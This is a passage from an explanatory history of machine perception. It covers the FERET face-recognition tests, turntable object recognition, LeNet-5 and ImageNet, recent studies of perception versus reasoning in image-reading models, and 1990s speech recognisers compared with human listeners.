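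A small set also makes the score depend on who happens to be in it. The FERET organisers split their gallery into six groups of about 200 people and scored every program on each. The programs' average score varied between groups from 80 to 94 per cent on pictures from the same sitting, and from 24 to 69 per cent on pictures taken on another date, which were available for five of the groups. The ranking of the programs also changed, with one University of Maryland entry coming third on one group and ninth on others. Two rival papers, each testing a different 50 people, could therefore both honestly report excellent results. MIT Media Lab's *FERET Database Demo* reports 99.35 per cent on two frontal views of 155 people, which is one mistake.

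### Light

In the four-pixel example, if Anna stands under a ceiling light that makes her cheeks 15 brighter and her eye sockets 15 darker, her picture reads 145, 145, 75, 75, and her coordinates become 20 and 30. She is now 30 away from her own stored picture and 28 away from Carla's, so the program identifies her as Carla. The light has changed Anna's picture more than replacing her with Carla would in ordinary light, where the two are only 22 apart. Correcting the overall brightness does not help, because the total has not changed.

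Adini, Moses and Ullman (1997), in *Face Recognition*, measured this effect by photographing 25 men without beards or glasses, lining up each face with marked positions and moving the light from the left side to the right. They counted a face as missed if any other man's picture, taken in the same light, was closer to it than the man's own picture in the other light. Comparing the photographs pixel by pixel missed all 25 and confused each man with all the others. Moses had already reported the general finding, in an earlier publication of the research also titled *Face Recognition*, that changes in light and viewing direction almost always alter a picture more than a change of person does. Ho and Kriegman later made the same point with a handful of pictures, in which four different people in the same light differed less from each other than the photographs in a comparison row did.

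Researchers had hoped to get round the problem by processing pictures first, for example by keeping only the outlines or the differences between neighbouring pixels. Adini and colleagues tried 107 such treatments. Most still missed more than half the faces. The best kept mainly horizontal features, such as the eyebrows and the mouth, and missed five of the 25 men.

Making a program better at handling one kind of change could make it worse at handling another. A program that compared plain pixels recognised every man when he smiled, but it missed about a third of the smiling faces after the images went through one treatment of the kind that helped with lighting. No single correction would be enough, because real photographs vary in several ways at once.

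People did much better with the same photographs. After learning several of the faces, they identified them in new light or from a new angle more than 97 per cent of the time. With the pictures upside down, their score for new lighting fell to 89 per cent. Turning a picture upside down doesn't change how the light falls on the face, so people must rely partly on their knowledge of how upright faces look. There is a mathematical reason to expect this, since no measurement of a picture is both unaffected by light and useful for telling objects apart if the objects can have any shape. A program that deals only with faces may escape that limit, but only by using facts about faces.

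Eigenfaces used principal component analysis, which picks the directions in which the training pictures vary most, whatever the cause. Gross, Shi and Cohn (2001) pointed out in *Quo vadis Face Recognition?* that most differences between face pictures come from outside causes such as lighting and viewing angle. Some of the coordinates that eigenfaces used to describe a face therefore largely recorded where the light came from.

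The University of Maryland's program added a step based on linear discriminant analysis, which needs several pictures of each person in the training set. The method finds directions in which pictures of different people lie far apart and pictures of the same person lie close together, so it gives less weight to differences among one person's pictures. In March 1997 the program had the lowest verification error on three of the four kinds of picture.

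USC's program, the best on changed lighting, laid a net of points over the face and described the pattern around each point with filters that respond to stripes of various widths and angles. It then compared the patterns and the distances between the points. Both programs improved on eigenfaces by using more information about what stays constant in a face, but their equal error rates were still at least eight times as high on year-old pictures as on pictures from the same sitting.

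### Time

Turk and Pentland had expected ageing to cause little trouble, because a face changes gradually and the system could keep up by recalculating its eigenfaces now and then. That is reasonable for an office camera that sees the same people every week. But a police file or passport office may hold only one old picture of a person, and FERET's gallery imitated that situation.

In the 2004 rerun, eigenfaces named the right person for only 22 per cent of the pictures taken at least a year later. For the other 78 per cent, somebody else's picture was closer than the person's own. According to Gross and colleagues, these people had returned after 540 to 1,031 days, so the longest gap was under three years, in which an adult's face ages very little.

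Much of the drop in scores probably came from conditions that happened to differ between the two dates. Phillips and colleagues, writing about the 1995 test, blamed lighting more than elapsed time, since the photographers had to reassemble their equipment for every session. Scores for separate groups of people also suggest that elapsed time mattered less. The programs averaged 24 per cent on a group whose second pictures came an average of 9.9 months after the first, and 52 per cent on a group with an average gap of 10.7 months.

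Lighting does not explain everything, though. Gross and colleagues tested programs on pictures of 116 people taken two weeks apart in the same pose and lighting, and the programs consistently did worse than on pictures taken on a single day. People hardly age in two weeks, but their hair, make-up, stubble and muscle tension change. Gross and colleagues list these changes, along with ageing, among the ways time alters a face. FERET could not separate them from ageing, so its tests on year-old pictures measured the combined effect of a new session, a new haircut and a slightly older face.

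### What has changed since

Ahonen and colleagues showed in 2004 that better features could recover much of the loss. Their program compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and writes 1 for a neighbour at least as bright and 0 for a darker one. If the centre has brightness 4 and the neighbours, clockwise from the top left, have 5, 9, 1, 6, 3, 2, 7 and 4, the code is 11010011. Doubling every brightness leaves the code unchanged. The program divides the face into 49 windows, counts how often each code occurs in each window, and compares the counts between faces, giving extra weight to the windows that proved most informative.

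It named the right person for 97 per cent of the same-sitting pictures, 79 per cent of those with changed lighting and 64 per cent of those at least a year old, nearly three times the eigenface score. The lighting figure is slightly high because half of those pictures were used to set the weights. On the other half, the score was 77 per cent.

The larger gains came later, when programs began to learn their features from very large collections of photographs. The next section describes this change for objects in general.

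NIST has continued testing face recognition programs. In its 2018 evaluation, the best program searched for a face among 12 million people, about ten thousand times as many as in FERET, and missed the right person in roughly 0.2 per cent of searches. The best program in 2014 missed about 4 per cent.

Those figures are for good portrait photographs, mostly front-facing police pictures. NIST attributed most of the remaining misses to many years of ageing, injuries and poor picture quality. In 2019 NIST also found that many programs wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were African American or Asian than when they were white, although the most accurate programs showed much smaller differences. Most programs still cannot tell identical twins apart.

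## Objects: from turntable pictures and handwritten digits to ordinary scenes

In the FERET tests, lining up the eyes put roughly the same part of every face on the same pixel. Photographs of kitchens have no such common layout. One photograph may show thirty objects of different kinds, at unknown places, sizes and angles, some partly behind others.

### Why a mug is harder than a frontal face

A mug seen from the side looks roughly like a rectangle with a loop attached. The loop disappears after a quarter turn, and from above the mug looks like a ring.

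If a cereal box hides the left half of a mug, half of the pixels that would have shown the mug show the box instead. A method that compares whole pictures counts all of those pixels as differences, although a person could recognise the mug from the visible half.

The program also has to work out which pixels belong to the mug. It could look for outlines, but a printed stripe on the mug may produce a sharper edge than the boundary between a white mug and a white wall. People know that the stripe is part of the mug because they have already recognised the mug. Separating an object from its surroundings, called segmentation, therefore seems to depend on recognition, but the program must segment the object before it can compare it with stored examples.

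Face recognition means identifying an individual, while naming an object usually means assigning it to a category. A kitchen chair has four legs, an office chair stands on one column, and a beanbag chair has no legs. People made all three for one person to sit on, which is a fact about their use. The pixels of a small table resemble those of a kitchen chair more than the pixels of a beanbag chair do.

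### Twenty objects on a turntable

Most earlier recognition programs relied on geometry. A programmer described each object's shape, and the program searched the picture for matching edges and corners. Murase and Nayar (1995), in *Visual Learning and Recognition of 3-D Objects from Appearance*, dropped the description of shape and had the program store what each object looked like from many directions. Their method has five steps:

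1. A motor turns the object on a turntable while a camera photographs it every few degrees. In the main experiments they took 90 pictures, 4 degrees apart, under each of five positions of a lamp on a robot arm, which made 450 pictures per object.
2. The program separates the object from the background with a brightness threshold and sets the background to zero. It then scales the object to a standard size, in a picture 128 pixels square, and evens out the overall brightness.
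3. It applies principal component analysis, as eigenfaces do, and records each picture as a point with at most 20 coordinates instead of 16,384 numbers.
4. It joins the points for successive positions with a smooth curve. A small turn usually changes the picture only slightly, so neighbouring points lie close together, and a full turn brings the curve back to its start. When the lamp moves too, the curve becomes a surface.
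5. It treats a new picture in the same way and finds the nearest curve, which identifies the object. The nearest place on that curve shows how far the object has turned.

The curve lets the program recognise positions that are missing from the stored pictures. Suppose two coordinates are enough to describe each picture, and the program has stored a mug at (4, 0) and, after a 30-degree turn, at (0, 4). It has also stored a tin at (3, 3) and (6, 6). A new picture of the mug, about halfway between the two stored positions, falls at (2.2, 2.1). The nearest stored picture is of the tin, 1.2 away, while both pictures of the mug are more than 2.7 away. But the line segment joining the two mug points passes only 0.2 from the new picture, and the tin's segment comes no closer than 1.2, so the program correctly answers "mug".

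Murase and Nayar tested two sets of four objects, each with 1,080 new pictures taken at positions between the stored ones. On the first set, recognition was poor with fewer than four coordinates and almost perfect with ten. Thirty positions per object, 12 degrees apart, were enough. The program's estimate of how far the object had turned was off by an average of half a degree with 90 stored positions and one degree with 18.

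They then built a system for 20 objects, some with shiny surfaces and intricate textures that would have been very laborious to describe by hand. The system took less than 12 hours to learn from 72 pictures of each object, taken 5 degrees apart. It could then recognise an object in less than a second on a workstation of the time, and it identified the object correctly in all 320 test pictures.

That perfect score depended on the conditions. The camera and lighting stayed the same. Each object appeared alone and unobstructed, against a dark background that made the threshold in step 2 reliable. The turntable rotated the objects about a single axis, and the system only had to choose among those 20 objects, so it never had to recognise a mug it had not stored. Murase and Nayar called segmentation a "serious problem" in general scenes and said that the method could not cope with an object that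 was largely hidden.

Taking more pictures would not easily have removed the restriction on viewpoint. An object's orientation in space is described by three angles, and covering all three in 4-degree steps would take a few hundred thousand pictures of each object, even with the same lighting throughout.

The group also published its pictures for other researchers to use. *Columbia Object Image Library (COIL-100)* (Nene, Nayar and Murase, 1996) described 7,200 colour photographs, which showed each of 100 objects in 72 positions against a black background and were scaled to a standard size. For an earlier set of 20 objects, Columbia University offers a version with the background removed and each picture cropped to the smallest square around the object. It offers pictures with the background left in for only five of those objects. Columbia did not keep the unprocessed pictures for the 100-object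 library. Anyone who tested a program on the processed pictures was therefore testing recognition after segmentation had already succeeded.

Murase and Nayar later tried to deal with varying backgrounds by comparing only the pixels inside the object in every training picture. Edwards and Murase developed this into a mask that adapts to the picture. Leonardis and Bischoff (2000) objected that the approach could cope with an object being hidden only by other objects the system already knew, and not by unfamiliar things or new backgrounds, both of which are found in ordinary rooms.

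### How LeNet-5 read a digit

Each handwritten digit is a category, since no two people write a 4 in exactly the same way, but there are only ten digits. The best-known program for reading them is a neural network called LeNet-5. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) wanted to replace hand-chosen features with features learned directly from the pixels.

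An ordinary neural network connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. With a picture 32 pixels square and a first layer as large as LeNet-5's, that would take about 4.8 million connection strengths. The network would also have to learn to detect the same stroke separately at every position. LeNet-5 avoids both problems with convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in the picture.

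In this example, the detector is three pixels wide and three high, and each of its rows holds the weights −1, 0 and 1. The program lays it over the picture, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the nine results. It then moves the detector one pixel to the right and repeats the calculation. In the table, every row of the picture is the same, with 0 for blank paper and 1 for ink.

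| Each row of the picture | Detector's output at four positions |
|---|---|
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 0, 3, 3, 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 0, 0, 3, 3 |

The detector responds where paper meets ink and gives zero elsewhere. Moving the ink one pixel to the right moves the response one pixel to the right and changes nothing else. The network needs only nine weights for this detector, however large the picture is.

The next layer makes the exact position matter less by averaging neighbouring outputs. Averaging the first row of outputs in pairs gives 1.5 and 1.5, and the second row gives 0 and 3. Averaging those pairs again gives 1.5 in both cases, so the small shift has disappeared. LeNet-5 alternates detecting and averaging in this way:

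| Layer | Output | Learned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 6 maps, 28 × 28 | 156 |
| Averaging | 6 maps, 14 × 14 | 12 |
| Convolution | 16 maps, 10 × 10 | 1,516 |
| Averaging | 16 maps, 5 × 5 | 32 |
| Convolution | 120 numbers | 48,120 |
| Full connection | 84 numbers | 10,164 |
| Comparison with ten stored patterns | 10 distances | none |

A map is the grid of outputs from one detector. Each detector in the first layer covers 5 by 5 pixels, so it has 25 weights and one added constant, and the six detectors need 6 × 26 = 156 settings. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so they respond to larger parts of the picture. A unit in the second convolution layer depends on an area 14 pixels square, and one in the third depends on the whole picture. LeCun and colleagues gave the example of the digit 7, which such layers can recognise by combining the end of a horizontal stroke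 at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a vertical stroke lower down.

The last layer compares the 84 numbers with a stored pattern for each digit and chooses the closest. People drew these patterns as stylised digits on a 7-by-12 grid, and training determined the other 60,000 settings. Training corrects these settings using a procedure called back-propagation, which works backwards through the layers from the error in the final answer, calculating how a small change in each setting would affect that error.

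The digits came from NIST, which had collected them from Census Bureau employees and high-school students. The employees' writing was much cleaner, so LeCun and colleagues mixed the two collections to make 60,000 training pictures and a test set of 10,000. They kept the students who wrote the test digits out of the training set. After 20 passes through the training pictures, which took two or three days on one processor, LeNet-5 misread 0.95 per cent of the test digits. Adding 540,000 artificially shifted, stretched and slanted copies reduced this to 0.8 per cent, or 82 digits. Some of the 82 were ambiguous, but people could easily read several others.

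Other methods did worse on the same pictures. A program that labelled each digit by its most similar training picture misread 5 per cent, and an ordinary neural network with 300 units in its middle layer misread 4.7 per cent. The only method that did well without built-in knowledge of pictures was the support vector machine, a general method for separating classes, which misread between 0.8 and 1.4 per cent depending on the version. LeCun and colleagues remarked that it would have done as well if the pixels had been scrambled in the same way in every picture. Convolution uses the fact that neighbouring pixels are related, and LeNet-5 needed far less computing than the most accurate support vector machine.

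LeNet-5 was also in commercial use, in machines that read millions of bank cheques a month.

### Where the two methods stopped

Each test digit was alone in its picture, centred and scaled to a standard size, on a plain background. LeCun and colleagues estimated that LeNet-5 could still read digits at up to about twice or half that size, shifted up or down by half their height, or tilted by 30 degrees. On a real cheque, though, the digits touch, and a person or program has to separate them.

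Separating a string of handwritten digits is a simpler form of the segmentation problem. The right half of a 4 looks like a 1, the right half of an 8 looks like a 3, and a stray mark enlarged to standard size also looks like a 1. LeCun and colleagues thought it almost impossible to find rules that would always cut a string in the right places. Their program made more cuts than it needed, had the network score the possible pieces, and chose the sequence of pieces with the best total. It could therefore settle where each digit ended after the network had assessed what the pieces might be.

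A program can test every group of fragments that might form a handwritten digit because writing runs in a line. If it has cut the line into 20 fragments, a digit must be one fragment or several in a row, which leaves 210 possibilities. If it has divided a photograph of a room into 20 patches, an object might be almost any group of patches that touch. Twenty patches have about a million groups, and although most are not connected, a real photograph has far more than 20 patches. The program would also have to choose among thousands of names instead of ten, including categories such as "chair" whose members differ much more than two people's 4s.

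The turntable system and LeNet-5 were both sound engineering, and LeNet-5 is recognisably the ancestor of later systems. Neither would have worked in an ordinary room, because both relied on people to segment the images, fix the size of the objects and supply a short list of possible answers beforehand. More pictures taken under those conditions would not have solved the problem, because they would have contained no clutter.

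### ImageNet in 2012

ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues began publishing in 2009, removed most of these restrictions. The photographs came from the web, and paid workers checked them and sorted them into categories. Its annual contest used about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, among them "folding chair", "rocking chair" and "barber chair". The objects could be anywhere in the picture, at any angle and against any background. Because many photographs show several things, a program could give five answers for each one and was marked wrong only if none of them was the correct label.

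Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet competition with convolutional networks, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their error rate was 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the second-best entry, which used hand-designed features. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, and one of their networks alone had an error rate of about 18 per cent.

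| | LeNet-5 (1998) | ImageNet winner (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 60,000 | 1.2 million |
| Input | 32 × 32, grey | 224 × 224, colour |
| Categories | 10 | 1,000 |
| Learned settings | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Training | 2–3 days on one 200 MHz processor | 5–6 days on two graphics cards for video games |

The network still relied on convolution and back-propagation, with five convolution layers followed by three fully connected ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues replaced the S-shaped function that LeNet-5 applied to each unit's total with a simpler one that changes negative totals to zero and leaves positive ones alone, which made training several times faster. With 60 million settings, the network could easily have memorised its training pictures, so they trained it on random crops and mirror images of them. They also switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers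 at each training step, which stopped units from relying too heavily on one another.

This network computed its answer from the whole photograph, without a hand-written segmentation procedure. Training reinforced its use of any pattern that helped predict the label, including patterns in the background. Nobody defined a chair for it either. It had to learn whatever visual properties the examples in each category shared, from up to about 1,300 examples per category.

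Most groups working on image recognition switched within a year or two to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. By 2015 the best entry had an error rate of 3.6 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for one person who trained himself on the categories and labelled 1,500 of the test pictures. Each photograph still had to fit one of 1,000 labels. Later models learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, so users could ask about any category they could name.

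### What image-reading models still get wrong

Current models that take both pictures and text describe ordinary photographs well, so researchers have moved to harder tests, in which a model must work out what several pictures have in common. When a model fails such a test, it may have misread a picture or drawn the wrong conclusion from pictures it read correctly. Three recent studies try to separate these causes and reach different conclusions about which matters more.

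*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on three sets of abstract puzzles. In one set, Mini-ARC, the solver infers a rule from small coloured grids shown before and after a change, then applies it to a new grid. Each model attempted the puzzles twice, first from the pictures alone and then from the pictures together with descriptions it had written of them. It described each picture without seeing the others, so a description could not reveal a rule that depends on comparing pictures.

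The descriptions raised the score from 8 to 20 per cent on Mini-ARC, from 62 to 73 per cent on a set of line drawings, and from 22 to 34.5 per cent on ACRE, a set of puzzles about which objects switch on a light. On ACRE, the weaker of the two models scored 82.5 per cent when the stronger one wrote the descriptions, not far below the 93 per cent that the stronger model scored alone. Wang and colleagues read samples of 50 to 100 attempts and attributed about 80 per cent of the failures to misreading.

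The study appeared in December 2025 and tested GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5, which were already old by then. Writing a description also gives a model an extra chance to work on the problem, so some of the gain may not come from better perception.

In *What Makes a Gavagai?* (November 2026), Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima reached a different result with newer models. The title refers to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's problem in which a stranger points at a rabbit and says "gavagai", and nothing in the scene settles exactly what the word means. They generated pictures of animals with controlled shapes, textures and patterns. The model receives one picture that shows a new concept and several that do not, and must decide whether further pictures show it. If the counterexamples share the first animal's texture and pattern but not its shape, the concept must be the shape.

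To separate errors of reasoning from errors of perception, the researchers tested 16 open-weight models, whose settings anyone can download. They gave each model the rule itself, then correct descriptions of every picture, and finally the model's own descriptions. The drop in score from the first test to the second measures the loss to reasoning, and the drop from the second to the third measures the loss to perception. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, Gemma 4 31B scored 1.00, 0.85 and 0.72, so it lost 0.15 to reasoning and 0.13 to perception. Reasoning was the larger loss for 12 of the 16 models.

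The two ways of counting skew the results in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong, so when a model misread a picture and would have reasoned badly anyway, they counted only the misreading. In their Mini-ARC sample of 50 puzzles, the descriptions reduced misreadings from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. In the Japanese test, a model that cannot reason from correct descriptions scores close to guessing, so its own mistaken descriptions can hardly lower its score. Only four of the 16 models scored above 0.8 with correct descriptions, and three of those lost more to perception than to reasoning. Misreading may therefore lower scores most in models that reason well.

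Ogata and colleagues did not break down the errors of the two strongest commercial models they tested, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon. The models scored 0.89 and 0.90 when told that the concept was a shape, a texture or a pattern, and 0.71 and 0.75 without that hint. On photographs of newly described species, they scored about 0.95 when the counterexamples came from the same broad class of organism, such as insects, and about 0.76 when they came from the same genus, where the differences are small.

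In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026), Banwait argued that perception is the main limit in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games that come without instructions. He tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the opening level of one game. When the model received the screen as a grid of numbers, it used 200 to 300 moves and failed. With a picture of the same screen, it needed 12 to 24 moves. When it also received a list of the screen's parts and could write programs to plan its route, it needed 6. A person needs about 10. Shannon's chess program depended on an exact list of numbers, but here the model did worst with exact numbers. Banwait ran each condition only once, on one level, so the comparison shows that such a large difference can occur but not how often it does.

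His other evidence is mixed. He built a program that measures the layout of the screen and passes the results to an open-weight model, and he attributed 72 per cent of the points the model lost to misperception. That figure includes every point lost on unsolved levels, including levels the model never reached because it was stuck on an earlier one. It also comes from a run with the written measurements switched off, and with them on, the average score on the public games rose only from 59.4 to 63.5, based on one run each. Some of the errors he describes, such as deciding that a level could not be solved, could equally be counted as reasoning errors. Teams that use the strongest commercial models without a time limit report scores of 95 or more on the same games.

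Banwait's program was most reliable on geometry and least reliable on what things were for. It reconstructed the screen exactly in all 23 games he had kept out of its development. From the opening picture, however, it identified the object the player controls in only 6 of 14 games, and only 7 of the 29 objects it predicted would respond to a click did so. Like the use of a chair, these roles are not visible in a single picture. The program therefore labels each role it assigns as a guess and suggests a move that would test it.

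## Speech: machines against human listeners in the 1990s

Speakers leave no gaps between words. In a recording of "grey whales", "grey" runs straight into "whales", and nothing in the sound marks the boundary. LeNet-5's designers met a similar problem with touching handwritten digits, and solved it by scoring many possible cuts and keeping the sequence with the highest total score. Speech recognisers of the 1990s treated sound in much the same way, using a statistical method called the hidden Markov model.

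### From sound to phonemes

Makhoul and Schwartz (1994), in *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, explain the method, which in its simplest form has six parts:

1. The program cuts the recording into overlapping slices 20 milliseconds long, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. One second of speech gives 100 slices.
2. It measures how strong the different frequencies are in each slice, and replaces the measurement with the most similar of 256 stored patterns.
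3. It has a small model of each phoneme, a basic unit of speech sound such as the vowel in "grey". The model has three states, which correspond roughly to the beginning, middle and end of the sound. Each state can produce any of the 256 patterns, with a different probability for each.
4. A dictionary spells every word in phonemes, so the program can link phoneme models into words and words into sentences.
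5. A word-sequence model gives the probability of each sentence before the program takes any account of the sound.
6. A search finds the most probable sentence, given both the sound and the word-sequence model.

In a Markov model, the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. The states are hidden because the recording contains only the sound patterns they produce, and different sequences of states could have produced the same patterns.

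A version with three patterns instead of 256 is small enough to work through. Suppose the model of a vowel has these probabilities:

| State | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| End | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

After each slice the model either stays in the same state or moves on to the next, with probability 0.5 each way. The recording gives the patterns A, B, B, C. If the model spends one slice in the beginning, two in the middle and one in the end, the probability of the patterns is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7. Multiplying this by 0.5 for each of the three steps between slices gives about 0.022. Spending two slices in the beginning, or two in the end, gives about 0.007. The program keeps the highest figure, 0.022, and compares it with the figure from every other phoneme's model. Because the model can stay in a state for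 any number of slices, it can match both slow and fast speakers. The most probable route through the states also shows where the sound starts and stops, so nobody has to mark the boundaries in advance.

The number of possible routes grows exponentially with the length of the recording. The Viterbi algorithm avoids trying them all by keeping, at each slice, only the best route into each state. It can safely drop the others because what happens next depends only on the present state. Its work is proportional to the number of states times the number of slices. Chess has no such shortcut, even with alpha-beta pruning. Recognisers with large vocabularies also dropped routes that looked improbable, which saved more time but could occasionally lose the right sentence.

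Training needs only recordings, their text and the dictionary. The program starts with rough settings, uses them to line up the text with the sound, and then re-estimates the settings from that alignment. About five passes are usually enough.

One model per phoneme is not enough, because the mouth starts moving towards the next sound before it finishes the current one. The vowel is the same in "grey" and "whales", but it looks different on a plot of the frequencies because it falls between r and w in the first word and between w and l in the second. Developers therefore built a separate model for each phoneme with each pair of neighbours. Forty phonemes give 64,000 such combinations, although only a few thousand occur in practice. Makhoul and Schwartz report that using these models roughly halved the errors.

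### Word sequences and perplexity

The usual word-sequence model of the 1990s was the trigram, which estimates the probability of each word from the two words before it. Developers obtained the probabilities by counting in large collections of text, which by the mid-1990s ran to more than 300 million words. To choose a sentence, the program multiplies two numbers:

P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

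In this invented example, someone says "grey whales" and shortens the second vowel. The word-sequence model uses pairs of words instead of triplets. The first number on the right comes from the phoneme models and the second from the word-sequence model. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

| Candidate | Fit to the sound | First word | Second word after the first | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
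| grey whales | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 4 × 10^-8 |
| great whales | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 1.2 × 10^-8 |
| grey wells | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 2.5 × 10^-9 |

"Grey wells" fits the sound best, but "wells" rarely follows "grey", so the program correctly chooses "grey whales". In most accents "grey wails" sounds the same as "grey whales", so only the word-sequence model can separate them.

Perplexity measures how many words, on average, a word-sequence model leaves the recogniser to choose among at each point, as if all were equally likely. If the model gives a test text of M words the probability P, the perplexity is P^(−1/M). In the example, the model gives "grey whales" a probability of 0.001 × 0.02, or 0.00002, so the perplexity is 1/√0.00002, or about 224. Random digits have a perplexity of 10.

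### Lippmann's comparison

The usual score for a recogniser is the word error rate, the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a percentage of the words spoken. By the mid-1990s the best systems had error rates below 10 per cent on sentences read aloud in a quiet room. To compare machines with people, Richard Lippmann of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory collected the lowest published machine error rates for several kinds of speech and looked for tests of human listeners on the same or similar material (*Speech recognition by machines and humans*, 1997).

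| Material | Perplexity | Machine errors | Human errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits | 10 | 0.72% | 0.009% | 80 |
| Naval database queries, read aloud | 60 | 3.6% | 0.1% | 36 |
| Business news, read aloud, with car noise | 45–160 | 12.8% | about 1% | about 13 |
| Telephone conversation | 80–150 | 43% | 4% | 11 |

The digit figures count whole strings that contain any mistake, and the others count words. The perplexity ranges cover several versions of each collection.

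Some of the human figures rest on little evidence. The figure for naval queries comes from one listener, who missed 3 words out of 2,561. The figure for digits comes from three listeners, who heard only the 70 recordings that earlier listeners had misheard at least once in a degraded version. The 4 per cent for telephone conversation is the error rate of the court reporters and temporary staff who transcribed the calls. Linguists and speech scientists worked it out by checking more than 14,000 words, and Lippmann got it from a personal communication. The machine figures were generous, since each came from the best system for that material, and no single system could have matched them all. Correcting for all this would change the ratios but not close gaps this large.

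In the most thorough test, researchers added noise recorded in a car at about 60 miles an hour to sentences from the Wall Street Journal. At the loudest level, the speech had only ten times the power of the noise. The recogniser's error rate at this level was 12.8 per cent after it had adapted to a sample of the noise, and more than 40 per cent without adapting. *Benchmarking Human Performance for Continuous Speech Recognition*, by Deshmukh, Duncan and colleagues, reports that 12 listeners made 1.0 per cent errors without noise and 1.1 per cent with the loudest noise. The listeners could replay the sentences, and the researchers corrected their spelling of well-known names, which halved the error rate. Many of the remaining mistakes came from inattention, and a majority vote among three listeners reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent.

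Changing the microphone had a similar effect. When a cheap desktop microphone replaced a headset, the best recogniser's error rate rose from 6.6 to about 24 per cent, while that of a committee of three listeners rose from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. Even people listening to a foreign language did better than machines in a test without added noise. Dutch listeners had an error rate of 7.4 per cent on English business news, compared with 2.6 per cent for native speakers and an average of 12.6 per cent for three good recognisers.

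Perplexity does not explain why telephone conversation was so much harder for machines than business news, since the ranges for the two overlap.

### Pronunciation and word order

A 1995 study by the research institute SRI isolated the effect of speaking style. People talked freely over the telephone, then later read transcripts of their own conversations aloud and also acted them out as if they were talking freely. The recogniser's error rate was 52.6 per cent on the conversations, 37.4 per cent on the acted versions and 28.8 per cent on the readings. Ostendorf, Byrne and colleagues point out in *Modeling Systematic Variations in Pronunciation via a Language-Dependent Hidden Speaking Mode* that the words and speakers were the same throughout, so the difference must come from how people pronounce words when they are not reading.

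In casual speech, "because" may lose its first syllable, and small words can last only a few thousandths of a second. "Going to" becomes "gonna" before a verb, but not before a place name. Adding such pronunciations to a recogniser's dictionary can account for these variations, but it also makes more words sound alike. When Ostendorf and colleagues tried it, one recogniser's error rate fell from 39.0 to 37.6 per cent, while another's stayed at about 47 per cent.

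Speaking style accounts for a little under half of the 52.6 per cent. The readings still produced more than four times as many errors as business news read into a good microphone. Telephone lines carry only part of the frequency range of speech, and people talking freely break off, repeat themselves and interrupt each other. ISIP, a speech laboratory at Mississippi State University, also lists background music, television and other voices as causes.

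The second experiment removed the help that word order gives. On the naval queries, the recogniser normally used a list of which words could follow which, and its error rate was 3.6 per cent. When it had to treat all 1,000 words in its vocabulary as equally likely at every point, the rate rose to 17 per cent. The closest test of human listeners used nonsense sentences such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive", made by picking words at random from 1,000 words of one syllable. Three listeners got 2 per cent of the words wrong. These sentences were not the naval ones, and only two people had recorded them. But the listeners could write down any English word, while the recogniser had only its 1,000, so the comparison gave the machine an advantage.

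People could therefore identify words from sound alone far better than the recogniser, which normally relied on word order to make up for poor recognition of the sounds. A test on telephone calls about credit cards supports this. A program searched the calls for 20 keywords and often mistook "car" or "far" for "card". Listeners who heard little more than the suspect word could reject most of these false alarms. With two seconds of speech on either side, they judged all but 8 of 2,314 extracts correctly.

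People were also better at using context. In a game of guessing the next word of a sentence, their perplexity was at most a third of the trigram models'. Lippmann thought research should address both weaknesses, along with noise and spontaneous speech.

He also named two abilities that an open domain requires and that recognisers lacked almost entirely. They could not tell when a word was missing from their dictionaries or when a sound was not speech. Recognisers searched for the best-scoring sentence and always returned one, so a surname outside the dictionary came out as other words, and a passing noise could come out as a well-formed sentence. In practice, users had to wear a microphone close to the mouth or press a switch before speaking.

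### The dispute over steady improvement

Makhoul and Schwartz had given their account at a colloquium of the US National Academy of Sciences, where they called the recent advances a "paradigm shift". In a US government research programme, word error rates had fallen by a factor of five in five years. Stephen Levinson, who introduced the session, asked the speakers how their best systems compared with people. Levinson (1994), in *Speech Recognition Technology*, records that both speakers and many of the audience agreed on three propositions:

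- The best experimental systems made only about ten times as many errors as people.
- The systems that eventually matched people would work much like the existing ones.
- The technology was already commercially viable.

Levinson rejected the claims about the size of the gap and the design of future systems. He compared recognisers to earth-centred astronomy, which described the planets' paths by adding circles upon circles. It predicted their positions well, at first better than the theory that replaced it, but did not explain what moved them. Speech researchers, he argued, were similarly improving the conversion of sound into words while ignoring meaning, which is what speech is for. He expected that a machine able to extract the meaning would also get the words right. He repeated the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's warning that climbing a tree is not progress towards the moon, even though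 the first few metres go in the right direction.

He predicted that speech recognition would improve "painfully slowly", and that human-level recognition would be everywhere in 40 to 50 years, after a change in the underlying science.

Lippmann's figures partly support the optimists on the size of the gap, since machines made about 11 times as many errors as people on telephone calls. But on those calls people missed 4 words in a hundred, while machines missed 43. The ratio was larger on easier speech.

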